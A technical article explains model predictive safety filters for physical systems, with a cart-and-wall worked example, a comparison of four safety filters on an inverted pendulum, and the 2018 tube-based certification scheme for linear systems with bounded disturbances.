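# Model predictive safety filters and predictive safety certification

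## How a predictive safety filter works

A predictive safety filter is a program that sits between a potentially unsafe controller and the physical system it controls. The controller can be a neural network trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning), a person at a joystick or an ordinary hand-tuned control law. At every time step, the controller proposes a command, and the filter searches for a plan that begins with this command and ends in a condition already known to be safe. If such a plan exists, the filter passes the command through unchanged; otherwise, it sends the nearest command that does have such a plan. The method is also called model predictive safety certification.

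### Why obeying the limits now is not enough

In control engineering, a system's *state* is the set of numbers that describe its current condition, such as position and speed. Its *input* is the command it receives, such as steering or thrust. *Constraints* are limits on either one. For example, a car has to stay on the road, which limits its state, and its brakes have a maximum force, which limits its input.

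An unsafe input seldom violates a constraint immediately. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, a tutorial by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, gives the example of a car in a bend. If the steering angle fails to match the curve for a fraction of a second, the car is still on the road, but it may have reached a position, speed and heading from which the driver can no longer keep it there. The rest of this section uses a simpler example, a cart that rolls towards a wall at the 10 m mark and can brake at no more than 2 m/s². At 9.5 m and 2 m/s, the cart violates no constraint, but it needs 1 m to stop and the wall is only 0.5 m away.

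So a safety filter has to keep the system away from states like that, as well as from the wall itself. It can do this by keeping the system in a *control invariant set*, which is a set of states where every state has some admissible input that leads to a next state also in the set. If the whole set lies within the constraints, a system that starts there can stay within them forever. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) treats invariance as the central idea behind this kind of safety. The other main families of safety filter also use invariance.

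The cart's largest control invariant set is easy to describe if one ignores the time steps. It contains every state in which the braking distance fits into the remaining space. But Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) note in *Predictive control barrier functions* that computing a safe set and a controller to go with it is very difficult in general, and that designers must either accept a cautious approximation or restrict themselves to systems with about three or four state variables. A drone has more state variables than that. The predictive safety filter avoids computing the large set. It needs only a small control invariant set, which can be as simple as "standing still", and it plans from the system's current state to check whether the system can reach that set.

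### The optimization problem

A predictive safety filter uses the planning method of *model predictive control* (MPC). An MPC controller uses a model of the system to plan a finite number of steps ahead (the *horizon*, $N$), applies the first input of the plan, measures the new state and plans again. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) gives the standard form, in which the controller minimizes a cost that describes the task, subject to limits on the states, the inputs and the plan's final state. A predictive safety filter keeps these limits but leaves the task to the other controller, and minimizes the change to that controller's command instead of the task cost.

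Let $x(k)$ be the state at time step $k$ and $u_{\text{prop}}$ the *proposed input*, the command that the other controller wants to apply. The filter solves

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \quad & \lVert u_{\text{prop}} - u_0 \rVert \\
\text{subject to} \quad & x_0 = x(k), \\
& x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), \quad i = 0,\dots,N-1, \\
& x_i \in \mathbb{X}, \quad u_i \in \mathbb{U}, \quad i = 0,\dots,N-1, \\
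& x_N \in \mathcal{S}_f ,
\end{aligned}
$$

and applies $u_0$, the first input of the solution. This is the basic form that Wabersich and Zeilinger give, and it has changed little since.

The top line measures the distance between the proposed input and $u_0$, the input that the filter will apply. The later inputs $u_1$ to $u_{N-1}$ don't appear in it, so the filter can choose whichever values allow $u_0$ to be closest to the proposal. When the minimum is zero, the filter applies the proposed input unchanged.

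The condition $x_0 = x(k)$ makes the plan start from the system's current state. The next line contains the model $f$, which takes a state and an input and returns the state one step later. This *nominal model* leaves out disturbances and modelling errors, so a filter for a real machine needs some margin for both. The line after that imposes the constraints at every step of the plan. $\mathbb{X}$ is the set of permitted states (the road, the free space in front of the wall), and $\mathbb{U}$ is the set of inputs that the hardware can deliver.

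The last line is the terminal condition, which requires every plan to end in the *terminal set* $\mathcal{S}_f$. This set is control invariant, lies inside the constraints, and is known before the system starts. Without this condition, a plan could end at full speed a centimetre from the wall and still count as valid, because the crash would happen just beyond the horizon. The simplest terminal set is a single equilibrium, a state in which some admissible input holds the system still. Wabersich and colleagues call this choice rather conservative, and there are several ways to compute larger sets around an equilibrium.

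Some filters omit the terminal condition. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) describes one such filter for automated parking, and the car never collided in 100 simulated scenarios. But the car in their model can brake from 3 m/s to a standstill in one step of 0.1 s, so it has hardly any states from which a collision is unavoidable, whereas a loaded lorry has many.

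A *backup plan* is a sequence of inputs that satisfies all the constraints of the problem, including the terminal condition. The *implicit safe set* contains every state from which at least one backup plan exists. Checking whether a state belongs to this set requires running the optimization to see whether it has a solution, because the set is not written as a formula or stored in a table.

How hard the problem is to solve depends on the model. Schoellig and colleagues point out that with linear dynamics and linear constraints it is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly and reliably. With nonlinear dynamics it becomes a nonconvex program, for which a solver may find only a local solution, or may fail to find a solution even when one exists. In both cases the filter avoids a large computation beforehand but must solve the problem again at every time step.

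The filter above minimizes only the change to the current command, even if this requires larger corrections later. An ideal filter, as Wabersich and colleagues define it, would minimize the total change to the commands over all future time, for example by braking gently now to avoid braking hard later. That would require having every future proposal in advance, but a learning agent or a human driver supplies only the current one. If some future proposals are available, the designer can add them to the objective.

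### Why a solution now means a solution later

The filter's optimization problem must have a solution at every step, because otherwise the filter has no certified input to send. It therefore relies on *recursive feasibility*, which means that if the problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. The proof is short, and MPC researchers used it long before anyone applied it to safety filters.

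Suppose the problem has a solution at time $k$, with inputs $u_0^*, u_1^*, \dots, u_{N-1}^*$ and planned states $x_0^*, x_1^*, \dots, x_N^*$. The filter applies $u_0^*$. Assume for now that the model is exact, so the system moves to the next planned state, $x(k+1) = x_1^*$.

At time $k+1$ the filter needs a plan of $N$ steps from $x_1^*$. The old plan still supplies $N-1$ of them, and following these would take the system to $x_N^*$, which lies in the terminal set. One input is missing. Because the terminal set is control invariant, there is an admissible input $\bar{u}$ that keeps the system in the set for one more step, that is, $f(x_N^*, \bar{u}) \in \mathcal{S}_f$. Drop the first input of the old plan, append $\bar{u}$ at the end, and the result is

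$$
u_1^*,\; u_2^*,\; \dots,\; u_{N-1}^*,\; \bar{u}.
$$

This sequence satisfies all the constraints. It starts from the state at time $k+1$ and follows the model. Its first $N-1$ inputs are admissible because they were admissible in the old plan, and $\bar{u}$ is admissible by choice. Its states before the final one are $x_1^*$ to $x_N^*$. The constraints on the old plan keep all of these except $x_N^*$ in $\mathbb{X}$, and $x_N^*$ is also in $\mathbb{X}$ because the terminal set is inside the constraints. The final state is in $\mathcal{S}_f$. A backup plan therefore exists at time $k+1$ and, by the same argument, at every later time. Since each solution must have the current state in $\mathbb{X}$, the system never violates a constraint.

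The filter need not choose the sequence in the proof. That sequence serves only to show that at least one backup plan exists, and the optimization may well find another that stays closer to the new proposal.

The proof does not depend on the proposed input, so the guarantee holds for any controller, including a half-trained network that issues random commands. When the network changes, the filter needs no retraining and the guarantee needs no new proof. The guarantee does require an exact model, a control invariant terminal set, an initial state from which a backup plan exists, and a solver that finishes in time. If a gust of wind or a worn brake pushes the system out of the implicit safe set, the guarantee no longer applies, and the filter needs another recovery mechanism.

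The implicit safe set is control invariant, since the filter's input always keeps the state inside it. The set also never shrinks when the horizon grows, because any valid plan of $N$ steps becomes a valid plan of $N+1$ steps when an input that keeps the state in the terminal set is appended. Planning thus turns a small invariant set into a larger one, and Wabersich and colleagues observe that with a long enough horizon the result can come close to the largest invariant set.

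### Why the backup plan usually stays on paper

Every plan ends at a standstill, but the system can keep moving because the filter applies only the first input of each plan and then makes a new plan. As long as the proposed inputs are harmless, this first input is the proposed input itself. Each new plan pushes the planned stop back by one step, so it always lies some steps in the future.

The filter's backup plan need not serve the task at all, unlike the plan in ordinary MPC, which the designer wants the system to follow as closely as possible because it is the best way of doing the task. Wabersich and colleagues note that the backup plan can use much simpler behaviour than the other controller is attempting. A racing car, for example, needs a backup plan for slowing down and staying on the track, even though that plan may be useless for winning. The system carries out the backup plan only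 when the other controller's proposals leave no alternative.

### A cart and a wall

In the cart example, the time step is 0.5 s, the acceleration can range from −2 to +2 m/s², and the position may not exceed 10 m. The terminal set consists of all states in which the cart is at rest anywhere up to the wall. The speed can therefore change by at most 1 m/s per step. Because the acceleration is constant during a step, the distance covered is 0.5 s times the average of the starting and ending speeds.

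The cart is at 7 m and moves at 2 m/s. The learning controller outputs full acceleration, +2 m/s². The horizon is $N = 4$ steps, so the filter predicts two seconds ahead.

Try the proposal first. After one step the cart would move at 3 m/s. Braking as hard as possible from there gives speeds of 2, 1 and 0 m/s, so it does come to rest in time. Write $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ for the speeds after the first three steps. The distance covered in a plan that ends at rest is

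$$
0.5 \left( \tfrac{2}{2} + v_1 + v_2 + v_3 + \tfrac{0}{2} \right) = 0.5\,(1 + v_1 + v_2 + v_3),
$$

which for speeds of 3, 2 and 1 m/s makes 3.5 m. The cart would stop at 10.5 m, half a metre inside the wall. The filter cannot pass the proposal.

The cart has 3 m in which to stop, so $v_1 + v_2 + v_3$ can be at most 5. Braking at full strength after the first step gives $v_2 = v_1 - 1$ and $v_3 = v_1 - 2$, so $3v_1 - 3 \le 5$ and $v_1 \le 2.67$ m/s. Going from 2 m/s to 2.67 m/s in half a second takes an acceleration of 1.33 m/s². The filter returns this value, which is a little less than the learning controller requested. The backup plan is +1.33, −2, −2, −1.33 m/s², which brings the cart to rest exactly at the wall.

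One step later it is at 8.17 m and moving at 2.67 m/s. The shifted plan from the proof is −2, −2, −1.33, 0, which continues the planned braking and then keeps it at rest. This plan is available whatever the learning controller proposes next.

If the horizon is shortened to $N = 3$, only two steps remain after the first, and the cart can shed at most 2 m/s in those two steps. Its speed after the first step therefore may not exceed 2 m/s. The cart is already moving at 2 m/s, so the filter returns 0. The wall's position does not enter into this calculation, so the result would be the same if the wall were a kilometre away. The table gives the filter's response to the same proposal for other horizons.

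| Horizon $N$ | Input applied, wall at 10 m | Input applied, wall far away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no solution | no solution |
| 2 | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | +1.33 m/s² | +2 m/s² |
| 5 or more | +1.43 m/s² | +2 m/s² |

A short horizon limits the cart's speed. Since the cart has to be able to stop in the $N-1$ steps after the first, the filter never lets it accelerate beyond $N-1$ metres per second, even on an empty track. To travel at 10 m/s, the cart needs a horizon of at least 11 steps. The benefit of adding steps eventually disappears. At 7 m, going from three steps to four makes a great difference, going from four to five makes very little, and going beyond five changes nothing. The speed limit is partly due to the terminal set. If the set also contained moving states with enough room to brake, a shorter horizon would be enough, but the set would take more work to compute.

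The small gain from the fifth step comes from a plan in which the cart goes about 2 cm past the wall between two time steps and rolls back to the 10 m mark by the second. The optimization with $N = 5$ allows this because the constraints apply only at the sampling instants. If the limit held at every moment, the answer would be 1.40 m/s². The proof above covers the discrete-time model, so a designer who wants it to hold for a real wall must use shorter steps or leave a margin.

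Suppose the cart starts at the 0 m mark at 2 m/s, with $N = 4$ and a controller that always proposes zero acceleration. The cart covers one metre per step. For nine steps, at each metre mark from 0 to 8 m, the filter finds a backup plan to stop before the wall, so it passes the proposal and the plan goes unused. At 9 m, the stopping distance equals the distance left, so the filter returns an acceleration of −2 for two steps and the cart comes to rest at the wall.

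### Origins

Two ingredients of a predictive safety filter, the terminal set and the supervision of an untrusted controller, were already in use by 1998. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes its terminal condition as common in predictive control and cites a 1998 paper by Chen and Allgöwer, which used one in an MPC scheme with guaranteed stability for nonlinear systems. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) described software that let engineers introduce new control programs while the plant was running, and demonstrated it on a vapour deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing. Simplex switches to a provably safe baseline controller when a safety violation is imminent. To decide when to switch, the designer has to identify a recoverable region, the set of states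 from which the baseline controller can still keep the plant safe (Yang, Islam and colleagues, *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*).

In 2011, Gillula and Tomlin applied this pattern to learning systems. They used a model to compute a safe set, along with a safety controller that overrides the learning algorithm whenever the system would otherwise leave the set. Computation was the bottleneck, because methods that treated the problem as a game against the worst possible disturbance could find the largest safe set but scaled badly, while approximations that scaled well could give needlessly small sets.

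*Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, March 2018) replaced the precomputed set with a plan that the computer renews at each step. The scheme covered linear systems with bounded disturbances. Its general form required the terminal set to be safe but not invariant, so the optimization could become infeasible, in which case the scheme used the last stored plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger showed that an invariant terminal set restores recursive feasibility and makes this fallback unnecessary. In December 2018 they extended the method to nonlinear systems with models learned from data and named it the "predictive safety filter". They justified separating safety from the task on the grounds that a filter only has to keep the system safe, which is generally easier than finding the best policy under constraints.

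## Four safety filters compared on one inverted pendulum

The predictive safety filter is one of several methods that keep a system inside a control invariant set. These methods differ in how they describe the set and in what they do when the system reaches the set's edge. Wabersich and colleagues built four of them for the same inverted pendulum, a rod that must balance upright on a motorized hinge, and gave them the same dangerous commands. The pendulum has only two state variables, so each safe set can be drawn in two dimensions.

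### The pendulum and its limits

The state consists of the lean $\theta$, in radians from upright, and its rate of change $\dot\theta$. The input is the torque $u$ at the hinge. The pendulum moves according to

$$
\ddot\theta = \frac{g}{\ell}\sin\theta + \frac{u}{m\ell^2},
$$

with a mass $m$ of 2 kg, a length $\ell$ of 1 m and a gravitational acceleration $g$ rounded to 10 m/s². The motor delivers at most 3 N·m in either direction. The constraints allow a lean of up to 0.3 rad (about 17 degrees) and a speed of up to 0.6 rad/s.

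The motor is weak for this job. At full torque it accelerates the pendulum by 1.5 rad/s², and beyond a lean of about 0.15 rad gravity pulls harder than that. A pendulum at rest at 0.2 rad is well within both limits, yet it will fall whatever the motor does. If one replaces $\sin\theta$ by $\theta$, an error of less than 2% in this range, a short calculation gives the states from which the motor can still prevent a fall:

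$$
\left|\,\theta + \dot\theta/\sqrt{10}\,\right| \le 0.15 .
$$

About half of the permitted states meet this condition, and they form the largest control invariant set.

The proposed input is +3 N·m for two seconds, −3 N·m for the next two and +3 N·m for two more. An ordinary stabilizing controller then takes over for the last four seconds. Without a filter, a pendulum that starts upright and at rest passes the point of no return after 0.22 s but doesn't break the speed limit until 0.33 s.

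### Switching to a linear regulator

The simplest filter switches to a safe controller at the edge of a known safe set, much as Simplex does. The safe controller here is a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard feedback law designed for a linear approximation of the pendulum. Its torque is $-40.62\,\theta - 13.69\,\dot\theta$.

The justification is Nagumo's 1942 theorem that a set with a smooth boundary is invariant exactly when, at every boundary point, the state moves into the set or along its edge. The regulator meets this condition on any small enough ellipse around the upright position. Wabersich and colleagues enlarged the ellipse until the regulator's torque reached 3 N·m somewhere inside it, then checked numerically that the true, nonlinear pendulum also stays inside.

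The published parameters imply that the ellipse covers 17% of the permitted states, about a third of what is possible. It is small because this one regulator must hold the pendulum inside it, and the regulator applies full torque only at the extremes.

The filter kept the pendulum safe, but the torque chattered. At the edge of the ellipse, the regulator pushes the state inwards, the filter then passes the proposal again, and the proposal pushes the state back out. In theory, the filter could switch infinitely often in finite time. To prevent this, the simulation runs the regulator for at least 0.01 s whenever the filter activates it.

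### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability removes the dependence on one particular regulator. It considers every possible control and computes the largest control invariant set directly. Let $d(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the nearest limit, negative if the state is already beyond it. The *value function* is

$$
V(x) = \max_{u(\cdot)} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; d(x(t)),
$$

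where $x(t)$ is the path that starts at $x$ under the control signal $u(\cdot)$. It gives the closest approach to a limit under the best possible control. If $V(x)$ is at least zero, some control keeps the system within its limits forever; if it is negative, none does.

Trying out every control signal is impossible, so the method uses dynamic programming. Write the dynamics as $\dot x = F(x,u)$. The value function then solves the partial differential equation

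$$
0 = \min\Big\{\, d(x) - V(x), \;\; \max_{u \in \mathbb{U}} \nabla V(x)\cdot F(x,u) \Big\}.
$$

The first term means that the distance at closest approach can't exceed the present distance. The second applies wherever the closest approach is still to come, and there the best input keeps $V$ constant.

Solving this equation for the pendulum on a 101 by 201 grid, with a 2.5 s horizon, took about a minute on a laptop. The filter passes the proposed input while $V(x)$ is above 0.02, a margin for numerical error. Otherwise it applies the input that maximizes $\nabla V \cdot F$, which is always full torque in one direction or the other because torque enters the equation of motion linearly.

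The reachability set contains the regulator's ellipse by a wide margin, so the filter intervened less often and the torque chattered less. Some chatter remained because the filter still switches between commands at the set's boundary. Blending the two commands near the boundary is a common remedy.

The size of the grid limits the method because the number of points multiplies with every added state variable. The pendulum needs about 20,000 points. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used nearly 160 million for a simple car with five state variables, and put the practical limit at about six variables on standard hardware. Even with only ten points per variable, a drone model with 12 variables would need a trillion.

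### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* (CBF) also describes the safe set by the sign of a function, but here the designer chooses the function. Call it $h$, with $h(x) \ge 0$ on the safe set. It is a CBF if every state in the set has an admissible input that satisfies

$$
\nabla h(x)\cdot F(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),
$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. On the edge of the set $h$ is zero, so the inequality forbids any further decrease, which is Nagumo's condition. Further inside, $h$ may decrease, but more slowly the closer it is to zero. The system therefore brakes on its way to the edge.

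At each instant the filter solves

$$
\min_{u \in \mathbb{U}} \; \lVert u - u_{\text{prop}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\cdot F(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).
$$

When the input enters the dynamics linearly, as torque does, this is a small quadratic program. With a single input, the inequality becomes an upper or lower limit on the torque, and the filter clips the proposed torque to that limit.

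For the pendulum, Wabersich and colleagues chose

$$
h(x) = 1 - \frac{\theta^2}{a^2} - \frac{\theta\dot\theta}{ab} - \frac{\dot\theta^2}{b^2}, \qquad a = 0.137,\; b = 0.274,
$$

and $\alpha(h) = 0.2\,h$, which means that $h$ may lose at most a fifth of its current value per second. The safe set is an ellipse that covers 19% of the permitted states. The chattering disappeared, and the torque jumped only when the proposal itself jumped.

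The drawback of this smoothness is earlier intervention. Suppose the pendulum is upright and moving at 0.1 rad/s when the proposed torque is +3 N·m. There is no danger yet, and both the switching filter and the reachability filter pass the command. In the CBF filter, $h$ is 0.867 and may fall by at most 0.173 per second. The inequality therefore limits the torque to at most −0.07 N·m, so the filter is already braking slightly. A larger factor in $\alpha$ relaxes this limit. With 2 instead of 0.2, the largest value that the design condition allows, the limit at the same state would be +1.1 N·m.

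Finding a valid $h$ is the hard part. The choice of $a$ and $b$ for the pendulum filter had to account for the torque limit, and there is no general method for systems with limited inputs. Wang and colleagues simulated their five-variable car racing round a track and tried two textbook constructions that assume unlimited inputs. The car avoided a collision in 68 of 100 trials with a "high-order" CBF, in 86 with a "backstepping" CBF, and in all 100 with the value function from the grid.

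### The predictive filter

The predictive filter needs the pendulum in discrete time. Wabersich and colleagues used steps of 0.05 s and the Euler method, which assumes that the rates of change stay constant during a step:

$$
x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.05\,F(x(k),u(k)).
$$

(The printed version has two misprints, a factor of 0.5 and a misplaced bracket.) The terminal set, another ellipse around the upright position, covers 23% of the permitted states, more than the regulator's ellipse or the CBF's. With a horizon of $N=20$, the filter plans one second ahead, and the implicit safe set grows to about half of the permitted states. With $N=2$, it plans only a tenth of a second ahead, and the implicit safe set is only slightly larger than the terminal set.

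At $N=20$ the filter had a large safe set and produced a smooth torque. In the example above, where the pendulum is upright and rotating at 0.1 rad/s, the filter passes the +3 N·m unchanged because the pendulum is still inside the terminal set one step later. But it needed several orders of magnitude more computation per step than the other filters.

On the drawing, the $N=20$ set contains the reachability set because the reachability set was plotted with a margin of 0.02. It includes only states with $V(x) \ge 0.02$, from which the pendulum can stay at least 0.02 away from every limit. It is therefore the largest possible set for limits of 0.28 rad and 0.58 rad/s, while the predictive filter planned against the full limits of 0.3 rad and 0.6 rad/s.

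### How much each filter changed the commands

All the filters kept the pendulum within its limits. To compare how much they interfered, Wabersich and colleagues added up the difference between proposed and applied torque over the ten seconds. The table lists the filters from least to most interference. The set sizes follow from the published parameters and the linear approximation above.

| Filter | Share of permitted states in the safe set | Applied torque | Total change to the proposals |
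|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive, $N=20$ | about half | smooth | smallest |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | just under half | some chattering | second smallest |
| Control barrier function | 19% | smooth | middle |
| Switching to a regulator | 17% | strong chattering | second largest |
| Predictive, $N=2$ | at least 23% | – | largest |

The two filters with the largest sets interfered least, but the predictive filter with $N=2$ interfered most even though its set was larger than the CBF's. Similarly, on Wang and colleagues' race track, a neural network CBF wrongly rejected many safe states (an error rate of 37%), but the car drove further with it than with the nearly exact set from the grid, passing 90 markers on average instead of 80. Whether the set includes the states needed for the task seems to matter more than its size.

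The ideal filter, which is given every future proposal in advance, did far better than any of them. To approximate it, Wabersich and colleagues extended the predictive filter's horizon to 200 steps, covering the full ten seconds, and included the change to every command in the objective. This extended filter overrode proposals only during the first 1.8 s and passed all later ones unchanged, including the reversals at 2 and 4 s.

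This works because a torque of −3 N·m balances a pendulum that leans 0.15 rad in the positive direction. The filter brings the pendulum close to that lean before the proposal flips to −3 N·m at 2 s. A tiny offset then lets the pendulum tip over slowly, and by 4 s it leans the other way, where +3 N·m balances it. The manoeuvre requires a perfect model as well as perfect foresight, because an error at 2 s grows more than 500-fold by 4 s. The differences between the practical filters look small next to this solution.

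### Offline and online computation

The pendulum shows a general trade-off between offline and online computation. Reachability analysis does nearly all its computation in advance, for every state at once. The filter then only has to look up a value, and an engineer can inspect the whole safe set before switching the machine on. The predictive filter computes online instead, but it needs no grid and can therefore handle many more state variables. With a long enough horizon, both methods give the same safe set. A CBF filter needs little computation online and may also need little offline if somebody can find the barrier function, but its safe set is usually smaller than the largest possible one.

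Precomputed functions are also awkward to use when the limits change during operation, for example because a new obstacle appears. Wang and colleagues consider predictive filters better suited to this, since the next planning problem can include the new limits. Recomputing a value function during operation is possible for small systems. One implementation on specialized hardware solved a problem with four state variables four times per second.

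The filters also differ in how much of the future they take into account. A CBF filter makes the smallest correction at the current instant, even if this leads to larger corrections later. It accounts for the future only as far as the designer has built this into $h$. The reachability filter's value function covers the entire future, but the basic version of this filter does not minimize the deviation from the proposed input once it intervenes. The predictive filter falls in between because its horizon is finite.

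### Hybrids

Since reachability produces large sets and CBFs produce smooth corrections, an obvious idea is to use the value function as a CBF. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, give the reasoning. The safe set of any CBF is a control invariant set within the limits, so it must lie inside the largest one. The value function describes this largest set, and from its differential equation

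$$
\max_{u \in \mathbb{U}} \nabla V(x)\cdot F(x,u) \;\ge\; 0 \;\ge\; -\alpha(V(x))
$$

for every state in the set, which is the CBF condition.

The argument requires $V$ to have a gradient, and often it doesn't. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) calls the value function a natural CBF candidate, with a similar reservation. Starting from rest, the motor can just hold the pendulum at 0.15 rad, where $V$ is 0.15, but at 0.16 rad the pendulum falls and $V$ is negative. Over an infinite horizon, $V$ therefore jumps at the edge of the safe set. The 2.5 s horizon used in the comparison turns the jump into a very steep slope.

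Choi and colleagues changed the value function itself. Without disturbances, and for a horizon $T$, their *control barrier-value function* is

$$
B_\gamma(x) = \max_{u(\cdot)} \; \min_{0 \le s \le T} \; e^{\gamma s}\, d(x(s)), \qquad \gamma \ge 0 .
$$

The exponential factor is always positive, so it doesn't change the sign of any distance, and the set where $B_\gamma \ge 0$ stays the same. But the optimal control for $V$ never lets $V$ decrease, whereas the optimal control for $B_\gamma$ may let $B_\gamma$ decrease at a rate of up to $\gamma B_\gamma$. The filter can therefore use a quadratic program everywhere in the set instead of switching at the edge. In a simulation of a cart-like system with a disturbance, the controller reached its target with $\gamma = 0.5$ but not with $\gamma = 0$. The computation still needs a grid, which still limits the number of state variables.

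Designers can combine predictive filters and CBFs in several ways. They can impose a CBF inequality on each step of the plan, which makes the system brake gradually, or use a CBF's safe set as the terminal set. The second option also leads to the predictive control barrier function, which can guide a system back from outside its safe set. Designers can also run a planner at a low rate and a CBF filter at a high rate, so that the slow optimization doesn't have to run at the machine's control rate. Backup-set CBFs replace the optimized plan with a simulation of one fixed backup controller. For linear systems with convex constraints, *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) builds the barrier from a control invariant set that the designer already has. The filter keeps the exact shape of the set and gains an adjustable braking rate.

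Methods that replace the grid with a neural network combine reachability and prediction. Training adjusts the network until it satisfies the differential equation at many sampled states. States chosen at random are seldom near the edge of the safe set, where accuracy matters most. One earlier remedy was to generate training examples with a predictive controller, which requires solving many optimization problems.

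In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) instead calculate trajectories that only just avoid a violation. Such a trajectory touches the limit without crossing it, so it must run along the limit at the moment of contact. For the cart in front of the wall, this means reaching the wall at zero speed. They get the input from Pontryagin's maximum principle, a set of conditions that optimal trajectories satisfy. They then find suitable contact points and integrate the equations backwards in time from there. For the cart, this traces out every state from which full braking stops it exactly at the wall.

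For a car model with eight state variables, 60% of the networks' training samples came from near the boundary and the rest from the interior. In the smaller networks with the shortest training, the failure rate was 0.66 with uniform boundary samples and 0.30 with calculated boundary trajectories. The overlap with a reference safe set rose from 0.40 to 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match. The reference came from a larger network because nobody can compute the exact set for this car. With more training the advantage shrank, and the failure rate fell to about 0.08.

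Dallas and colleagues also tested the learned function in a real car, driven by a person trying to race round an oval track. The filter cut the motor torque before each bend, slowing the car from 13.5 to 9.7 m/s, and corrected the steering by up to 0.6 rad near the edges of the track. The car stayed on the track throughout. The filter solves no planning problem while driving, because the prediction is already in the learned function, and each step takes about 3 ms. But a network with a failure rate of 0.08 in simulation lacks the guarantee that recursive feasibility gives a predictive filter with an exact model.

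## Linear systems with bounded disturbances: the 2018 certification scheme

That guarantee depends on an exact model, but wind, friction and modelling errors push real machines off their planned paths. If the designer knows how large these disturbances can get, a modest change to the optimization restores the guarantee. Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 scheme for linear systems makes this change using a technique from robust MPC.

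### Separating the plan from the error

The real system moves according to

$$
x(k+1) = A\,x(k) + B\,u(k) + w(k), \qquad w(k) \in \mathcal{W},
$$

where $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices and the disturbance $w(k)$ is unknown but always lies in a known, bounded set $\mathcal{W}$. The filter plans with a nominal state $z$ and a nominal input $v$, which follow the same equation without the disturbance. The real state differs from the nominal one by the error $e = x - z$. To keep this error small, the controller adds feedback to the planned input:

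$$
u = v + K(x - z), \qquad\text{so that}\qquad e(k+1) = (A + BK)\,e(k) + w(k).
$$

The plan does not appear in the second equation, so the designer can analyse the error once, offline, and the result holds for every plan. The designer needs a *robust invariant error set* $\Omega$, which means that if the error is in $\Omega$ now, it will still be there at the next step, whatever the disturbance.

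The system $x^+ = x + u + w$ has one state and one input, and its disturbance $w$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1. With a feedback gain $K$ of −0.5, the error follows $e^+ = 0.5\,e + w$. An error of at most 0.2 shrinks to at most 0.1, and the disturbance adds at most 0.1, so the error stays within 0.2. Without feedback, it could grow by 0.1 at every step and reach 1 after ten steps.

Now suppose the state must stay within ±1 and the input within ±0.5. The planner has to leave a margin of 0.2 in the state for the error and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 in the input for the feedback, so it plans with limits of ±0.8 and ±0.4. Reducing the limits in this way is called *constraint tightening*. The real state always lies within 0.2 of the planned one, in a band around the planned path called the *tube*, and the tighter limits keep the whole tube within the original limits.

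### The filter problem with a tube

In general, the tightened state constraint $\mathbb{X} \ominus \Omega$ contains every $z$ for which $z + e$ is in $\mathbb{X}$ for all errors $e$ in $\Omega$. The tightened input constraint $\mathbb{U} \ominus K\Omega$ works in the same way. At each time step, the scheme of Wabersich and Zeilinger solves

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u,\,z_0,\dots,z_N,\,v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}} \quad & \lVert u_{\text{prop}} - u \rVert \\
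\text{subject to} \quad & z_{i+1} = A z_i + B v_i, \quad i = 0,\dots,N-1, \\
& z_i \in \mathbb{X} \ominus \Omega, \quad v_i \in \mathbb{U} \ominus K\Omega, \quad i = 0,\dots,N-1, \\
& z_N \in \mathcal{S}_f \ominus \Omega, \\
& x(k) - z_0 \in \Omega, \\
& u = v_0 + K(x(k) - z_0),
\end{aligned}
$$

and applies $u$. Compared with the basic filter, the new feature is the second-last line. The plan may start anywhere within one error set of the measured state.

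This freedom can let the filter stay closer to the proposed input. In the scalar example, suppose the terminal condition allows any final nominal state within ±0.8, where a nominal input of zero holds it still. The system is at 0.7 and the proposed input is +0.5. If the plan had to start at 0.7, the nominal input could be at most 0.1, and the filter would return 0.1. But the plan may start at 0.5 instead. The nominal input is then 0.3, which takes the nominal state to 0.8, and the feedback contributes −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.1, so the filter returns 0.2. The real state ends up between 0.8 and 1.0. Any larger input could have pushed it over the limit, so in this small case the tube doesn't make the filter more restrictive than necessary.

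### Following the last stored plan

The scheme accepts a wider class of terminal sets than the basic filter does. Its terminal set only has to be *safe*, meaning that a known backup law satisfies all constraints forever from any state in the set, even if the system leaves the set. For the cart in front of the wall at 10 m, the set of all positions from 0 to 5 m with speeds from 0 to 2 m/s is safe but not invariant. A cart at 5 m and 2 m/s leaves the set when it brakes, but stops at 6 m. Engineers often know such a set from experience, without computing it.

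The price is that the shifted plan from the proof of recursive feasibility may no longer exist. After $N$ steps the plan ends in the safe set, and one step later the system may be outside it. The algorithm therefore stores its most recent plan and counts the steps since it found one:

1. If the optimization has a solution, apply its input, store the plan and set the counter to zero.
2. If it has none, add one to the counter. While the counter $i$ is at most $N-1$, apply $v_i^* + K(x - z_i^*)$, the $i$-th input of the stored plan plus feedback on the current error.
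3. Once the stored plan has run out, apply the terminal set's own backup law.

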